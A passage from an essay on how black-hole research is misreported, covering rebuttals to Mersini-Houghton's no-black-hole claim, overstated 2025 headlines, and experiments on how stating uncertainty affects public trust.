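Frans Pretorius, a physicist at Princeton, told The Daily Tar Heel that Laura Mersini-Houghton's model of the quantum effects was "dubious at best" (*Experts skeptical about black hole research*, 2014). Bill Unruh, who had worked on Hawking radiation since the 1970s, called her paper "nonsense" in an email that Orwig quotes in *Astronomers Got Peeved When Someone Wrote A Paper*. He later published two detailed replies with colleagues.

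Arderucio-Costa and Unruh (2017), in *Model for Quantum Effects in Stellar Collapse*, calculated how much energy quantum effects carry near a collapsing star. For one solar mass, they found about 10⁻²⁷ watts at the horizon. Mersini-Houghton's stars reach about 4 × 10⁵² watts, measured at the surface, whatever their mass, which is almost 80 powers of ten higher. Arderucio-Costa and Unruh used a simplified spacetime with one dimension of space, but they give reasons to expect the energy to stay finite in the real world too.

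The masses in her simulations are another reason for caution. The published comparison covers stars with masses of 4, 8 and 16 units. If these are Planck units, as the formula for Hawking radiation suggests, the heaviest star weighed about a third of a milligram. The Sun is some 10³⁷ times heavier, and Hawking radiation gets weaker as mass increases.

The second reply grants, for the sake of argument, that collapsing matter could radiate its energy away before a horizon forms. Chen, Unruh and colleagues (2017), in *Pre-Hawking radiation cannot prevent the formation of apparent horizon*, considered a thin shell that falls from rest and sends radiation outwards. The recoil pushes the shell inwards, closer to the speed of light. Eventually it could not emit any more without exceeding that speed. The largest fraction of its mass that it can lose is

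s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − R/r₀).

Here R is the Schwarzschild radius and r₀ is the radius at which the shell starts to fall. The limit is never more than 50 per cent. It is 47 per cent for a shell that starts at five Schwarzschild radii and 9 per cent for one that starts 1 per cent outside R. Some mass always remains to form a horizon, and Chen and colleagues conclude, "Black holes do form."

They were answering other physicists' models, in which the matter itself radiates. Their limit therefore does not apply directly to Mersini-Houghton's flow of negative energy, but the argument that the quantum effects are tiny does. A few theorists still pursue related ideas, and *Hawking radiation far away from the event horizon* (2024) describes the status of radiation before the horizon forms as unclear. But on the evidence so far, her conclusion is very probably wrong.

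### Two headlines from 2025

In May 2025 the science news site SciTechDaily ran *Are We Wrong About Black Holes?*, whose headline continued "A Radical Theory Challenges Einstein". The text came from Sissa Medialab, a science communication company, and was much more careful than the headline. It described *Towards a non-singular paradigm of black hole physics*, a paper by 21 physicists that grew out of a workshop. The physicists compared three kinds of model: the standard black hole, a "regular" one with a horizon but no singularity, and a mimicker with neither. They also discussed how future observations might tell these apart.

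The 21 physicists were not proposing a single radical theory, and according to the release, no observation had confirmed or excluded a singularity. A regular black hole contradicts claim 5 but agrees with claim 1. An accurate answer to the headline's question would be that physicists may be wrong about the centre and that most of them already suspected this.

Live Science's *Black holes may obey the laws of physics after all* reported Bueno, Cano and Hennigar's model of a black hole without a singularity. The headline treated black holes as real but implied that they had been thought to break the laws of physics. Hennigar's own statement was conditional: "If black holes do not have singularities, then they are much more ordinary." Cano called Einstein's equations extremely successful and said it was difficult to tell whether anyone could test the new model. The article left out a larger limitation,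 that the model applies to spacetimes with five or more dimensions, so readers could easily have thought it described the black holes in the sky.

### From a faulty model to a missing object

The simplest mistake in these reports is to drop a qualifier. Hawking denied that any collapsed object traps light permanently, but that doesn't mean there are no collapsed objects.

Another mistake is to treat a provisional claim as an unsupported one. In *Science facts and black holes*, a blog post about Mersini-Houghton's paper, Clegg rightly says that scientific models are always open to revision and that this does not make all theories equally good. He also recognizes that "near black holes" would still do everything astronomers attribute to black holes. Yet he calls black holes "something that we all knew was speculative". That reasonably describes the singularity, but not the mass that the star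 S2 orbits.

People also sometimes assume that once the leading model has a fault, every alternative is as good as any other. One reader commenting on the SciTechDaily article proposed that black holes are really "plasmoids", compact knots of electrified gas. Another defended a critic of black holes by noting that Galileo and Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, had once lacked credibility too. But scientists came to accept continental drift because of the evidence for it, not because it had once been rejected.

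A fault in one model does not raise the probability of every rival by the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist gives 55 per cent to a Kerr exterior with a singularity inside, 44 per cent to the same exterior without one, and 1 per cent to a plasmoid. If somebody proves that singularities are impossible, the second possibility rises to 44/45, or about 98 per cent, while the plasmoid rises only to about 2 per cent. Even that is too high, because a plasmoid would still have to supply the four million solar masses that hold S2 in its orbit.

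Opponents of evolution use similar reasoning when they call it "just a theory". In 2002 the school board of Cobb County, Georgia, put stickers calling evolution "a theory, not a fact" in biology textbooks. In everyday speech a theory can be a guess. Strassler explains that in physics it means a set of equations that people can use to make predictions, so by that standard Hawking's two pages were not a theory. Strassler's definition is too narrow for biology, since Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* contains no equations, but in both fields a theory can have overwhelming evidence behind it. Biologists argue about how much of evolution is due to natural selection and how much to chance without doubting that species share ancestors, and physicists can likewise argue about singularities without doubting claim 1. The stickers were part of a campaign against teaching evolution, though, whereas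 most of the reports about Hawking were careless.

### When "consistent with" becomes "proved"

Reports can also overstate the evidence. In 2014 Pretorius told The Daily Tar Heel that astronomers see very dense objects "that are consistent with being black holes". "Consistent with" means only that a black hole is one explanation that fits the data. Bergamaschi therefore objects when physicists write that a signal "demonstrates" black holes.

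The same newspaper article said Hawking had proved that Hawking radiation exists. He predicted it, but nobody has detected it from a black hole. The university's press release on Mersini-Houghton went further and said that scientists had found "fingerprints in the cosmos" consistent with the radiation. The release overstated both the evidence for Hawking radiation and the case against black holes.

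Images are easy to misread in this way. When a reader of the SciTechDaily article wrote that there are no black holes, another replied that "they have even been photographed". The first answered that somebody had photographed a phenomenon and labelled it a black hole. Both had a point, because the Event Horizon Telescope's images are good evidence for a compact object, but they are reconstructions from radio signals, and the edge of the predicted shadow appears well outside the horizon.

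Five years before the first image appeared, Pretorius correctly expected that a picture of a black hole's shadow would be the first direct evidence, but not definite proof. If people hear that astronomers photographed an event horizon, and a physicist later questions event horizons, they may think scientists have changed their minds about whether black holes exist.

### How audiences react to stated uncertainty

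Scientists and journalists may leave out qualifications because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the differences from the first group in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

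| Measure | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 0.45 higher | 1.17 higher |
| Trust in the number | 0.17 lower (may be chance) | 0.75 lower |
| Trust in the people who produced it | 0.02 higher (may be chance) | 0.28 lower |

If the answers follow bell curves, a person picked at random from the first group would have about a 70 per cent chance of trusting the number more than a random person who read the verbal warning. Compared with a person who saw the range, the chance would be 55 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. In a second experiment, the verbal warning again reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Across the experiments, it reduced trust in the number by about 0.55 standard deviations on average.

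*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17 per cent of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both the number and its source. Another study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found that a range also had little effect on trust in forecasts.

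Older results are more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews research in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty or competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of the opposite. Who admits the uncertainty may matter too. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which students who read news articles about cancer research rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy when the scientist pointed out the limits of the work. They did not rate the scientist's expertise any lower.

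Disagreement between scientists has a different effect. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which people trusted a scientist's claim less, by 0.39 standard deviations, if the person who disagreed was an expert on the subject. Only people with more scientific knowledge took the critic's expertise into account. A report on Mersini-Houghton should therefore say that Unruh had studied Hawking radiation for decades, and explain why that matters.

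None of these experiments was about black holes. Most concerned numbers and measured trust rather than whether people understood which claim was in doubt. A useful experiment would test whether readers of "physicists doubt the singularity" conclude that black holes might not exist. For now, the existing experiments give moderate support for being specific. "Our model of black holes is incomplete" resembles the vague warnings that reduced trust. So does Lewis's suggested headline, "black holes are more complicated than we thought", which is true but doesn't tell readers what is in doubt.

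### Wording that fits the evidence

A report can avoid most of these problems by naming the part of the model that is in doubt and giving the size of the uncertainty if someone has measured it.

| Subject | Misleading wording | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking's 2014 paper | There are no black holes | Hawking proposes that black holes do not trap light for ever |
| Mersini-Houghton's papers | Physicist proves black holes cannot form | A disputed calculation suggests that collapsing stars stop just short of forming a horizon |
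| Models without a singularity | Are we wrong about black holes? | Black holes may have no singularity, and no observation has yet tested this |
| The image of Sagittarius A* | Astronomers photograph an event horizon | A radio image shows gas around a dark object, and its estimated shadow matches a black hole's to within about 15 per cent |
| The orbit of S2 | Scientists prove there is a black hole | A star's orbit reveals a dark mass of 4.3 million Suns, and a black hole is the best explanation |

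These versions are longer, and headline writers have little space. But "Hawking: Black holes may not trap light for ever" is only two words longer than the headline *Nature* used.
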